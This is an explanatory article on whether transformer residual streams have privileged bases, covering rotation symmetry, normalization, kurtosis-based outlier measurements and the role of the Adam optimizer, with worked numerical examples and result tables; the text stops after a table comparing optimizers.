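# Whether transformer residual streams have privileged bases, and how toy models test such claims

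## What is the residual stream, and why might no direction in it be special?

The residual stream holds the intermediate results of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It consists of one vector, a list of numbers, for each piece of text in the input. Every layer reads these vectors and adds to them, and the model computes its next word from their final values. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, therefore spend much of their effort on the residual stream.

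Some numbers in the residual stream, or some combinations of them, might have a special role. If single numbers did, researchers could study a model by examining them one at a time. The transformer's design gives a reason to expect that they don't. Trained models depart from that expectation in ways that people have described as "privileged", although the findings differ considerably.

### How a transformer uses the stream

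A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The token's row is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The length of the row, called the model's width, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

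The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part has several heads, each of which copies information from the current and earlier positions into the current one. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a hidden layer, typically four times as wide as the stream, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden number, and shrinks the result back to the stream's width. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

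*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "residual stream" and the now usual picture of it. Each layer reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix, and writes by multiplying its own result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation in some MLP neurons, whose input and output weights pointed in nearly opposite directions.

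A vector of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A basis is a set of *d* independent directions that can be combined to make any vector in that space. The computer stores the stream as coordinates in one basis, but infinitely many others are possible. A subspace contains every vector that can be made from a smaller set of directions. Attention heads work on small subspaces, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can use the same stream without interfering with each other's information.

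### The rotation argument

The network reads from and writes to the stream only through matrices, so, as the 2021 framework points out, one could rotate the stream and every matrix that interacts with it and get the same behaviour. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) later stated this as a theorem in *SliceGPT*. Let R be a rotation, meaning any change of coordinates that preserves lengths and angles (including reflections), and let R⁻¹ be the rotation that undoes it. We can use these to build a second network from the first.

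1. Rotate every entry of the embedding table. Where the old stream started at x, the new one starts at Rx.
2. Before a layer reads the stream, a normalization step divides the vector by a multiple of its length. Rotation does not change length, so the new normalized vector is R times the old one.
3. Replace each reading matrix W with WR⁻¹. The layer now computes WR⁻¹Rx, which is Wx, exactly the numbers that the old layer computed.
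4. The heads and neurons receive their old inputs, so they produce their old results, however complicated the nonlinear operation in between.
5. Replace each writing matrix V with RV. The layer's contribution arrives in rotated form, and the sum of stream and contribution is R times the old sum.
6. Repeat this through all the layers, and put R⁻¹ into the unembedding matrix. The rotation drops out and the logits are the same as before.

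The fourth step holds even though nonlinear functions do not generally commute with rotations. As Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) point out in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, the reading matrix cancels the rotation before the nonlinearity and the writing matrix restores it afterwards. Attention patterns also stay the same, because the same R applies at every position and the queries and keys that a head uses to compare positions are unchanged. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) contains a block-by-block proof that covers attention.

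For example, suppose a residual stream has two coordinates and holds x = (2, 1), ignoring normalization. A neuron with input weights (1, 1) computes 2 + 1 = 3. Its nonlinearity is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so it outputs 3. Its output weights are (0, 1), so it adds (0, 3) to the stream, which becomes (2, 4). If the logits for tokens A and B are the first and second coordinates, A gets 2 and B gets 4.

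If we rotate the stream and the weights by about 53 degrees, (a, b) becomes (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). The stream now starts at (0.4, 2.2). The neuron's reading weights become (−0.2, 1.4), and it computes −0.08 + 3.08 = 3, as before. It now writes along (−0.8, 0.6), so it adds (−2.4, 1.8) and leaves the stream at (−2, 4). Token A's weights become (0.6, 0.8), which give −1.2 + 3.2 = 2. Token B's become (−0.8, 0.6), which give 1.6 + 2.4 = 4. The outputs are all the same as before, although every number stored in the stream has changed except the final 4, which matches by coincidence.

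The argument also holds in working models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied the matrices of a trained 200-million-parameter transformer by a random rotation and its inverse. Prediction error, which was about 3.02 nats before the rotation, rose very slightly on average, by far less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. Because rotation changes a model's output so little, *QuaRot* (2024) can use it to run language models in four-bit arithmetic, where a few extreme coordinate values would otherwise cause large rounding errors.

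Because of the symmetry, each possible model has infinitely many rotated versions that compute the same function, so nothing in the architecture distinguishes coordinate 17 from a random mixture of all the coordinates. The symmetry doesn't determine which version training will reach, nor does it make all directions equal once a model has its weights. In word embeddings, for example, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" gives a direction that tracks gender. A rotated version has that direction too, but it points elsewhere. The symmetry does yield a prediction if a model's feature directions are random relative to the axes. Each feature should then contribute roughly 1/√d of its size to each coordinate, which is under 3 percent for a width d of 1,280. Strong features should therefore spread thinly over the whole vector, and no single coordinate should stand out.

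### What normalization does to the symmetry

Without the normalization step the freedom would be larger still. One could double the first coordinate everywhere and halve the weights that read it, or apply any other invertible linear map and compensate in the matrices. Normalization rules most of this out. RMSNorm, the version in Llama 2 and many other current models, divides a vector by the root of the mean of its squared coordinates:

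RMSNorm(x) = x / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

RMSNorm's divisor depends only on the vector's length. Doubling the first coordinate turns (2, 1) into (4, 1) and changes its length from √5 to √17, but leaves (0, 1) with length 1. The necessary correction therefore differs from token to token, so no fixed matrix can supply it. A rotation changes no lengths, so the divisor stays the same. In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which does single out the axes, but one can remove those scales by folding them into the next matrix that reads the stream.

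The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each coordinate. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains this as removing the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). That direction is fixed relative to the stored coordinates, so it does not rotate with the model. In the example, subtracting the mean takes (2, 1) to (0.5, −0.5), but rotating first, subtracting the mean, and rotating back gives (0.18, 1.26).

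*KroQuant* (2026) includes a numerical test with random vectors of 64 coordinates and a random rotation. Normalizing in rotated coordinates and rotating the result back reproduced the ordinary RMSNorm output to within 0.0000017, whereas LayerNorm was off by as much as 0.92. This result is compatible with Elhage and colleagues' description of LayerNorm's dependence on the basis as small, because 0.92 is the largest error anywhere in the batch, and mishandling a single direction out of 64 can produce it. Ashkboos and colleagues remove this dependence by rewriting LayerNorm as mean subtraction, then RMSNorm, then learned scales and offsets. They move the mean subtraction into the preceding writing matrices and the scales into the following reading matrices. The converted network computes the same function, and its residual stream can be rotated freely.

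*Dead Directions* (2026) proves that the output of a LayerNorm never varies along one particular direction. The learned scales alone determine this direction, which is the all-ones direction when the scales are equal. RMSNorm has no such universal direction. So "no direction is special" is strictly false for LayerNorm models, but only by one dimension out of hundreds or thousands. The all-ones direction also weights every coordinate equally, so it is a poor explanation for why any particular coordinate would stand out.

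### The hidden layer of an MLP is different

The rotation argument fails inside an MLP because the nonlinearity there acts on each coordinate separately. If two hidden neurons have values (3, −1), ReLU gives (3, 0). If the pair is first rotated by the same 53 degrees, it becomes (2.6, 1.8). Both values are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1). The rotated layer computes a different function, and no adjustment of the surrounding matrices corrects the difference for all inputs.

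In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) classify the parts of a network by which changes of coordinates preserve their behavior. A hidden layer with the GELU nonlinearity allows only a reordering of its neurons, RMSNorm allows any rotation, and a purely linear layer allows any invertible map. They applied this classification to pairs of separately trained models, including GPT-2 models. For each pair, they estimated one rotation for the whole residual stream, reorderings of the MLP neurons, and a matching of the attention heads. They could then blend the two models' weights with little or no loss of performance, whereas reordering alone often failed. This is decent evidence that two training runs can reach much the same solution with differently rotated residual streams.

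The 2021 framework therefore uses the term "privileged basis" only where the architecture encourages features to line up with the coordinates. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a passage. The framework counts the tokens, the attention patterns and the MLP's hidden activations as having a privileged basis, but not the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features often fail to line up with the coordinates even where the architecture encourages it.

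One proposed reason is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles, but three can be 120 degrees apart. If one of three features stored this way is active at strength 1, it reads as 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. If two are active at strength 1, each reads as only 0.5. Superposition therefore works as long as features are sparse, meaning rarely active together. It works much better in high dimensions, where a great many directions can be almost at right angles.

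Superposition does not need a privileged basis, and it is likely to occur in the residual stream. According to the 2021 framework, halfway through a 50-layer model there are about 100 times as many neurons in earlier layers as the stream has dimensions, and about 100 times as many in later layers. The stream carries information between these two groups. If it does hold far more features than it has dimensions, most features cannot have a coordinate to themselves, whether or not the basis is privileged.

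### Four claims under one word

We can use the architectural definition to identify where to expect a privileged basis. In a trained model, we can instead measure whether the axes differ from randomly rotated ones. Researchers have since also used "privileged" to describe findings about directions that are not axes, and the term now covers at least four claims.

- **Unusual coordinates.** Some of the stored numbers behave differently from random mixtures of them, for instance by taking extreme values.
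- **Meaningful or recurring coordinates.** A single stored number tracks something that people can interpret, or the same coordinate plays the same part in separately trained models.
- **Low-dimensional activity.** The vectors that a model actually produces vary mostly within a few directions out of the thousands available.
- **Directions with a special function.** Some set of directions, along the axes or not, does a job that comparable directions do not do, such as carrying the concepts that a model can reason with and report.

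Rotating the whole model distinguishes claims about coordinates from claims about low-dimensional activity or functional directions. A random rotation leaves the model's computation unchanged but spreads an extreme coordinate across many moderate ones, so claims about coordinates apply only to one version of the model. Low-dimensional activity and functional directions survive because the pattern of variance and the special set of directions rotate with everything else. Evidence that activity is low-dimensional therefore cannot show that coordinates are privileged. For example, points scattered along the diagonal of a square fill one dimension out of two, but the two coordinates are exactly alike. However, one coordinate with enormous swings can account for most of the variance and make the activity of the whole stream look low-dimensional.

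A coordinate can have unusual statistics without being meaningful. For example, one that stayed near 50 at every token would be an extreme outlier but carry no information about the text. One that varied between −1 and 1 with the grammatical number of the subject would be easy to interpret, though its statistics would be ordinary. A coordinate with a clear meaning in one model may also have no counterpart in another, because the symmetry leaves nothing to align the axes of separate training runs.

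The variance of activity along a direction in the stream is a rough guide to that direction's importance. It is good enough for mild compression but too weak to identify what the direction does. Ashkboos and colleagues shrink models by deleting the directions with the least variance. They removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and kept 99 percent of its performance on their test tasks. Thrash and colleagues also considered how strongly the model's output reacts to a disturbance along each direction. When they removed 30 percent of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 11.8 to 57 using variance alone, and to 30 using both criteria. Some directions with little variance evidently matter a great deal to the output.

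Testing a claim about what a coordinate or direction does requires an intervention, and two are standard. The first, ablation, removes a component of the activations to see how the output changes, which helps show whether the model needs that component for some behaviour. Ablating a coordinate means setting it to zero. Ablating a direction u of length 1 means subtracting the part of the activation vector x that lies along u, which is (x·u)u. If x = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), that part is (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6). The second, steering, adds a multiple of u to x to see whether the output shifts as the supposed role of u predicts, which helps show whether pushing along u is enough to produce the behaviour.

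The effects of ablating a direction or pushing along it mean little without a comparison, because deleting a large part of any vector is likely to do harm, and so is a large push in almost any direction. In one check, Thrash and colleagues held the size of the disturbance fixed and varied only its direction, and the effect on the output still differed between directions. Such a difference can support a claim about a direction's function, whereas damage from an ablation with no matched control may reflect only how much of the vector it removed.

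## How can one tell that a trained model favours its own coordinates?

By the rotation argument, if training leaves the residual stream in an arbitrary basis, the numbers that a model stores should look much the same after a random rotation. Elhage and colleagues tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using their 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates. They first counted extreme values, then used kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that needs no cutoff for what counts as extreme.

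### Counting extreme values

The researchers defined an outlier as any single number in the residual stream with an absolute value above 6. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through the model and counted the coordinates at each layer that produced at least one outlier. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280.

Whether that is a lot depends on how large the ordinary values are. The batch contains about 168 million numbers per layer. If they were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a layer would produce a value beyond 6 about once in every three such batches. With a standard deviation of 2, each of the 1,280 coordinates would pass the cutoff hundreds of times per batch. Elhage and colleagues verified that 6 picks out the extreme tail in their own models, and other thresholds gave them a similar picture. But the cutoff is specific to those models, because the stream's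 scale is arbitrary. Doubling every embedding and every writing matrix doubles the whole stream, but normalization removes the factor before any layer reads it, so the doubled model computes the same function and can have a very different outlier count.

The cutoff of 6 comes from *LLM.int8()* (2022), a paper on quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Its method uses 16-bit arithmetic for any coordinate that contains an outlier and 8-bit arithmetic for the rest. The choice of 6 was practical, because it eliminated almost all the loss of performance. To study the outliers themselves, the paper uses a stricter definition, which requires the same coordinate to reach 6 in at least 25 percent of layers and at 6 percent of token positions. These percentages were also tuned, so that the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, has exactly one outlier coordinate.

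Under the stricter definition, models of up to 13 billion parameters had at most 7 outlier dimensions. A 6.7-billion-parameter model produced about 150,000 outlier values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all of them in 6 coordinates. Elhage and colleagues counted 20 to 60 coordinates per layer in a much smaller model, which is consistent with these results because they included any coordinate with even one extreme value among 131,072 positions.

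A fixed cutoff for outlier dimensions can transfer badly between models. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) applied the definition from *LLM.int8()* to a set of 6-billion-parameter models from Cohere and found no outlier dimensions. Even with the cutoff lowered to 4.2, the level at which Cohere's 410-million-parameter model had exactly one, most of the larger models had none. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) argue that a measure of outliers should not depend on the scale of the activations, a requirement that kurtosis meets.

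### Why the expected kurtosis is 3

For a vector x with d coordinates and mean μ, the kurtosis is

kurtosis(x) = [(1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)⁴] / [(1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²]²

Kurtosis gives extreme values great weight because it uses the fourth power, and its denominator cancels the overall scale. Elhage and colleagues compute it across the coordinates of the vector at one token, then average over many tokens. Heavy tails in a single coordinate across many tokens would be weak evidence that the model favours its axes, because a rarely active feature has heavy tails along its own direction in any basis.

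Their argument for an expected value of 3 runs as follows.

1. If the basis is arbitrary, each feature lies in a random direction relative to the axes.
2. The standard way to draw a random direction is to draw d independent Gaussian numbers and rescale them to length 1. This works because a Gaussian cloud with equal spread in all directions looks the same after any rotation. A random direction therefore has coordinates that look like a Gaussian sample.
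3. The activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is. Multiplying a Gaussian by a constant gives a Gaussian, and so does adding independent Gaussians.
4. The coordinates of the whole vector should therefore look Gaussian, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3.

In the trained model the average was far above 3, and Elhage and colleagues describe the distribution as "wildly non-Gaussian". When they applied one fixed random rotation to the same recorded activations, the average fell to almost exactly 3. This rotation changes only the coordinates used to describe the activations and leaves the model as it is. In a separate experiment, they rotated the model's weights to test whether the model still worked.

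The rotated activations are a better baseline than the four-step argument because they require no assumptions about features. A random rotation gives any vector a uniformly random direction, and the expected kurtosis of such a vector is 3(d − 1)/(d + 1), or 2.995 for 1,280 coordinates. Individual vectors scatter around that value by about 0.14, so a stored activation with a kurtosis of 10 is far above what an arbitrary basis would give.

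### A worked example

If one of 1,280 numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is replaced with 20, the mean barely changes and can be ignored.

- The squares add up to about 1,279 + 400 = 1,679, which is 1.31 per coordinate.
- The fourth powers average 3 for the ordinary coordinates, so they add up to about 3 × 1,279 + 160,000 = 163,837, which is 128 per coordinate.
- The kurtosis is 128 / 1.31², or about 74.

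One coordinate out of 1,280, with a value of 20, supplies 24 percent of the squared length and 98 percent of the sum of fourth powers. After a random rotation, that value contributes roughly 20/√1,280 = 0.56 to each coordinate. The vector's length is unchanged, but its largest coordinate is now about 4 and the kurtosis is back to about 3. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) includes a lemma showing that, under its assumptions, densely mixing d coordinates multiplies the excess kurtosis by a factor on the order of 1/d. In the example, that would reduce the excess from 71 to about 0.06.

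Kurtosis responds much more to one huge value than to several large ones. Four coordinates at 10 add as much squared length as one at 20, but give a kurtosis of only about 20. A single coordinate at 6, the threshold for counting as an outlier, gives 3.8.

### What the two measurements can miss

A high kurtosis may come from only one unusual axis. Without the coordinate at 20, the other 1,279 in the example have a kurtosis of 3 and are indistinguishable from a random mixture. The result would then support a claim about one privileged axis, but give no reason to think that the model's features line up with its coordinates in general. Recomputing the kurtosis without the few largest coordinates is an easy way to check whether they alone account for the high value.

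Averaging kurtosis over tokens can also hide differences between them. A mean of 74 could come from every token having a kurtosis of 74, or from 90 percent of tokens at 3 and 10 percent at 713. The first token of a sequence is a common source of extreme values, so *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports it separately. In a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 model trained for the paper, the average kurtosis was 1,657 at the first token and 352 at the others. Both are very high, so the first token alone does not account for the high kurtosis in that model.

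The first token can distort average kurtosis more in a short text than in a long one. A vector's kurtosis can't exceed roughly its width, and it approaches that limit when one coordinate is far larger than the rest. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, one extreme token can therefore add at most about 1.25 to the average over a 1,024-token sequence, but more than 100 to the average over a ten-token prompt. The limit also complicates comparisons between models, because a wider model can have higher kurtosis with a similar pattern of activations. Kaul and colleagues calculate that an outlier whose value equals the width D gives a kurtosis of about D − 4.

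Per-token kurtosis also does not depend on which coordinate is extreme. If the value of 20 moved to a different coordinate at every token, the average would still be about 74. The axes would still be privileged, since a random basis would not put large values on single coordinates, but no coordinate would be an outlier dimension in the usual sense. He et al. use a different quantity, also called kurtosis, that separates the two cases. They compute the root mean square of each coordinate over all tokens, then divide the mean fourth power of those d numbers by the square of their mean square. The result ranges from 1, when all coordinates are equally active, to d. It would be about 73 if the value of 20 stayed in one coordinate and about 1 if it moved around evenly. Readers comparing papers should check which kurtosis is reported, because "no outliers" corresponds to 3 for per-token kurtosis,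 1 for He et al.'s measure, and 0 for excess kurtosis.

A kurtosis of 3 does not show that the basis is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues note that it could also arise if the feature activations were themselves Gaussian, though they think this unlikely because many features seem to be sparse. If 1,280 features were always active with Gaussian strengths, a model could give each its own coordinate, and each vector would have a kurtosis of 3 even though every coordinate had a clear meaning. A more ordinary possibility is a coordinate that equals 1.5 for every token. That value does not stand out within a single vector, so neither the count nor the kurtosis would detect it.

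Both measurements are also limited to coordinates. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined 18 open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that variation between prompts is organized around the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict. That direction mixes many coordinates and changes with the prediction, so this kind of structure could be strong even in a model whose kurtosis was exactly 3.

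### Results from newer open models

The rotation check gives the same result in several newer models. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured the normalized residual stream as it enters each attention and MLP block, leaving out the first position and averaging over layers. They rotated it with a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign, so that each coordinate is spread evenly across all coordinates. The table gives the kurtosis for the base versions of four models, calculated by adding 3 to the reported excess kurtosis.

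| Model | Attention input, as stored | Attention input, rotated | MLP input, as stored | MLP input, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.4 | 2.98 | 7.5 | 3.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 143.0 | 2.86 | 73.7 | 2.94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 135.5 | 2.90 | 80.9 | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 231.4 | 2.87 | 231.4 | 2.88 |

These inputs were synthetic lists of random tokens, but ordinary text from Wikipedia gave similar results. For these models and for Gemma-2-2B, Sathyanarayanan and Xu also report the crest factor, which is the largest absolute value in a vector divided by its root mean square. It averaged between 7.5 and 25.8 in the stored coordinates and between 3.5 and 3.7 after rotation, close to what a Gaussian vector would give. The worked example has a crest factor of about 17.5, which is within the range for stored coordinates, so the sizes of its values are realistic.

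Part of the unevenness could come from the learned scales in the normalization step, so the table is not a pure measurement of the raw stream. Kurtosis also differs too much between Llama and Qwen for "about 100" to be a good summary of transformers in general.

The rotation has to mix all the coordinates for the comparison to work. Sathyanarayanan and Xu split the 9,728 coordinates in the hidden layer of Qwen3-4B's MLPs into 19 blocks of 512 and rotated each block separately. The kurtosis fell from about 460 to 8.9. It stayed above the 3.00 that a dense random rotation produced because each outlier could spread only within its own block.

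The number of dominant coordinates varies between models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds only one in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion instead of strictly left to right. This coordinate, number 3848, is up to five times as large as the next largest outlier and stays large at every position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five largest coordinates are similar in size, and which one is largest changes from layer to layer.

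### Coordinates that stand out in many layers

All layers share the same stream, so one can check whether the same coordinate is unusual throughout the model. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) measures this persistence as the share of layers in which the same coordinate is the top outlier, and measures the size of the outliers separately, by excess kurtosis.

Several studies report that outliers persist in particular coordinates, though often based on plots of activation size with no rotated basis for comparison. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) finds that outliers in Qwen2.5 line up along particular coordinates across layers. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) finds one such coordinate in a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds systematic outliers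 in LLaMA2-7B and 13B, LLaMA3, Mistral-7B, Phi-2, OPT-6.7B, MPT-7B and Falcon-7B, although those in OPT-6.7B are more dispersed.

Unlike activations, weights do not depend on the input text. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) searched the weights for unusual coordinates. An attention layer reads the stream through three matrices, which produce the queries, keys and values (Q, K and V), and writes back through an output matrix (O). Each coordinate of the stream corresponds to one column of Q, K and V and to one row of O. Dewage and colleagues computed the length of each of these columns and rows, and flagged any whose length was more than four standard deviations above the average for its matrix. They called a coordinate persistent if they flagged it in the same type of matrix in at least three layers.

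The study analyzed 11 models but reports persistent coordinates for only six. Of 768 coordinates, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base each had 11 persistent ones, and OPT-125M had 24. Of 4,096 coordinates, LLaMA-1-7B had 52, LLaMA-2-7B had 54 and LLaMA-3-8B had 164. Persistent coordinates therefore made up between 1 and 4 percent of the stream. The newest of the six models is LLaMA-3-8B, and the persistence results do not cover the Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 models in the study.

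Some coordinates stand out in the same attention matrix in most or all layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 2533 stands out in the query matrix of all 32 layers, in the key matrix of 12 and in the output matrix of 13. Coordinate 1512 stands out in the output matrix of all 32 layers but in few of the matrices that read from the residual stream, which suggests that attention writes to it heavily. Coordinate 4055 of LLaMA-3-8B similarly stands out in the output matrix of 30 layers and in none of the other matrices.

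Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that their work lacks comparisons with shuffled or randomly initialized weights. Even so, chance is an implausible explanation for the persistent coordinates. If column lengths were roughly Gaussian and independent between layers, a given coordinate would pass the four-standard-deviation mark in about 1 in 30,000 matrices, and repeats across 32 layers would essentially never happen. Randomly rotating each matrix on its residual-stream side would be a more direct control, since it keeps everything the matrix can compute and changes only the axes.

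The learned normalization scales are a more serious worry. In the LLaMA models, halving a coordinate's scale and doubling the matching columns of Q, K and V doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it makes those columns look exceptional. The scales can't fully explain the exceptional columns, because the three matrices share one set of scales and a small scale would lengthen the matching column in all three. In LLaMA-2-7B, 33 coordinates are persistent in the query matrices and 52 in the key matrices, but only 1 in the value matrices. The output matrices write to the stream with no such scale in between, so their 17 persistent coordinates are the clearest evidence in that model that training has treated particular axes differently.

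## Why do the coordinates become special: architecture, arithmetic or optimizer?

The rotation argument covers nearly everything that a transformer computes, so the special coordinates must come from one of its few exceptions or from training. Elhage and colleagues examined three candidates. LayerNorm depends slightly on the axes. Computers round the numbers they store, and the rounding error depends on the coordinates. Adam, for years the standard optimizer for language models, adjusts the step size of each weight separately. (An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient, the direction in which prediction error rises fastest, into a change of the weights.)

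Early experiments gave evidence against LayerNorm and rounding as the cause, which left the Adam optimizer as the remaining candidate. Later work confirmed that the optimizer has a large effect, but found that Adam produces extreme outliers only in some architectures.

### Normalization without axes

Elhage and colleagues removed LayerNorm's dependence on the axes by training a model with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector. The new model predicted text as well as the original, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed.

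He et al. found much the same in models with about 130 million parameters. Every kind of normalization they tried led to outliers, and kurtosis was highest with a kind that has no learned parameters. Outliers therefore don't require LayerNorm's dependence on the axes, at least under Adam. The learned scales matter much more with a different optimizer.

### Rounding errors

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested that finite precision might make the coordinates special. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses digits of the small one. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.123 gives 100. A model that kept its large and small features in separate coordinates would avoid this loss, so training might favour this arrangement.

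Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model, which mixed large and small features in every coordinate, but its prediction error barely changed. The model's particular axes therefore don't appreciably help it tolerate rounding in the forward pass. Rounding could still affect the gradients during training, so they also trained two models with rotations built in.

In the "shared rotation" model, each layer's output passes through a fixed random rotation before joining the residual stream, and each layer's input passes through the reverse rotation. The layers' weights therefore use different coordinates from the stream. Elhage and colleagues call the weights' coordinates the computation basis. Apart from rounding, this model is equivalent to the ordinary one because the rotations cancel. Only the additions within the stream happen in different coordinates. If rounding in those additions caused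 the outliers, the outliers should appear in the stream's coordinates.

The stored stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the same activations had tails about as heavy as the baseline's when rotated into the computation basis, the coordinates the layers use.

The "independent rotations" model uses a different random rotation for every read and every write, so a coordinate in one layer corresponds to a random mixture of coordinates in the next. Its stored stream also had a kurtosis of about 3. The activations had slightly heavy tails just before the MLPs' reading matrices, mostly in early layers. So a single layer can favour its own axes a little, but large outliers need many layers that share the same axes. Both rotated models reached the same prediction error as the baseline, which is good evidence that transformers do not need a privileged basis in the stream to learn well.

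The way the model stores its weights explains why the heavy tails follow the computation basis. A reading matrix has one column for each coordinate of the vector it receives, after any rotation. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is the error signal at output i times coordinate j of that vector. An optimizer that treats each weight separately therefore treats each coordinate of the computation basis separately. The stream's stored coordinates don't correspond to individual columns. When all the layers share a computation basis, the optimizer's effects on its coordinates can reinforce each other across layers.

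Few other parts of training could single out the axes. Gaussian initial weights have the same distribution after a rotation, and ordinary weight decay shrinks all the entries of a matrix by the same factor. Adam remained the strongest axis-dependent operation that Elhage and colleagues knew of. They attributed the effect to Adam only provisionally, because they had not trained a model with another optimizer and an unidentified mechanism might have been involved. They considered the case against rounding strong but not conclusive.

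### How Adam depends on the axes

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. With learning rate η and a small constant ε, it changes the weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

On Adam's first step, after bias correction, m equals the gradient g and v equals g². If ε is negligible, each parameter changes by −η times the sign of its gradient, regardless of the gradient's size.

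Suppose that two weights have the gradient (3, 1). Ignoring the minus sign and the learning rate, plain gradient descent takes the step (3, 1) and Adam takes the step (1, 1). If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Gradient descent steps along this new gradient, which rotates back to (3, 1), the same step as before. Adam again takes the step (1, 1), which rotates back to (1.41, 0), so it moves in a different direction even though the problem is the same.

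Increasing the constant ε weakens this effect. If ε is 10 in the example, Adam's first step is (3/13, 1/11), or about (0.23, 0.09), which is now close to the gradient's direction. He et al. found that raising ε from its usual tiny value reduced outliers in 130-million-parameter models, as expected if per-coordinate scaling causes them. In a 7-billion-parameter model, an ε of 10⁻⁵ brought peak kurtosis below 10 but slowed learning considerably.

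Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that gradient descent works the same way in any rotated basis, with or without momentum (a running average of past gradients). So does a version of Adam with a single step size for all the weights. Standard Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not, because they apply a nonlinear operation, such as squaring, to individual coordinates.

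Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function, but one copy had the query and key weights of each attention head rotated. Gradient descent kept the copies equivalent, apart from rounding noise. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56 percent. This rotation acts inside an attention head, so the experiment tests a different symmetry from the residual stream's, but Adam breaks both for the same reason.

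This leads to a specific prediction if the normalization has a single scale, the initial weights are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, and the optimizer is rotation-equivariant.

1. A rotated copy of the initial weights is exactly as likely as the original.
2. The two copies compute the same function, and their gradients differ only by the rotation.
3. The optimizer's steps also differ only by the rotation, so the copies remain rotated versions of each other throughout training.
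4. Each trained model is therefore exactly as likely as any of its rotated versions, and its kurtosis should be about 3.

The prediction holds for any dataset and any model size. If such a model has a kurtosis far above 3, some part of the training must still distinguish the axes.

### Adam against gradient descent

A direct test is to train the same model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A 2024 comparison did this using a 12-million-parameter transformer and TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with SGD and momentum. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same prediction error.

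The experiment used one dataset and one small model. It shows that changing the optimizer can create outliers in that model, but it does not show conclusively that Adam causes them in transformers generally. The SGD result is safer to generalize because the symmetry argument predicts it at every model size.

Kaul and colleagues ran a broader comparison with a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model on ordinary web text. All the models in the table used a single-scale normalization and a modified softmax in the attention heads.

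| Optimizer | Perplexity | Mean kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |

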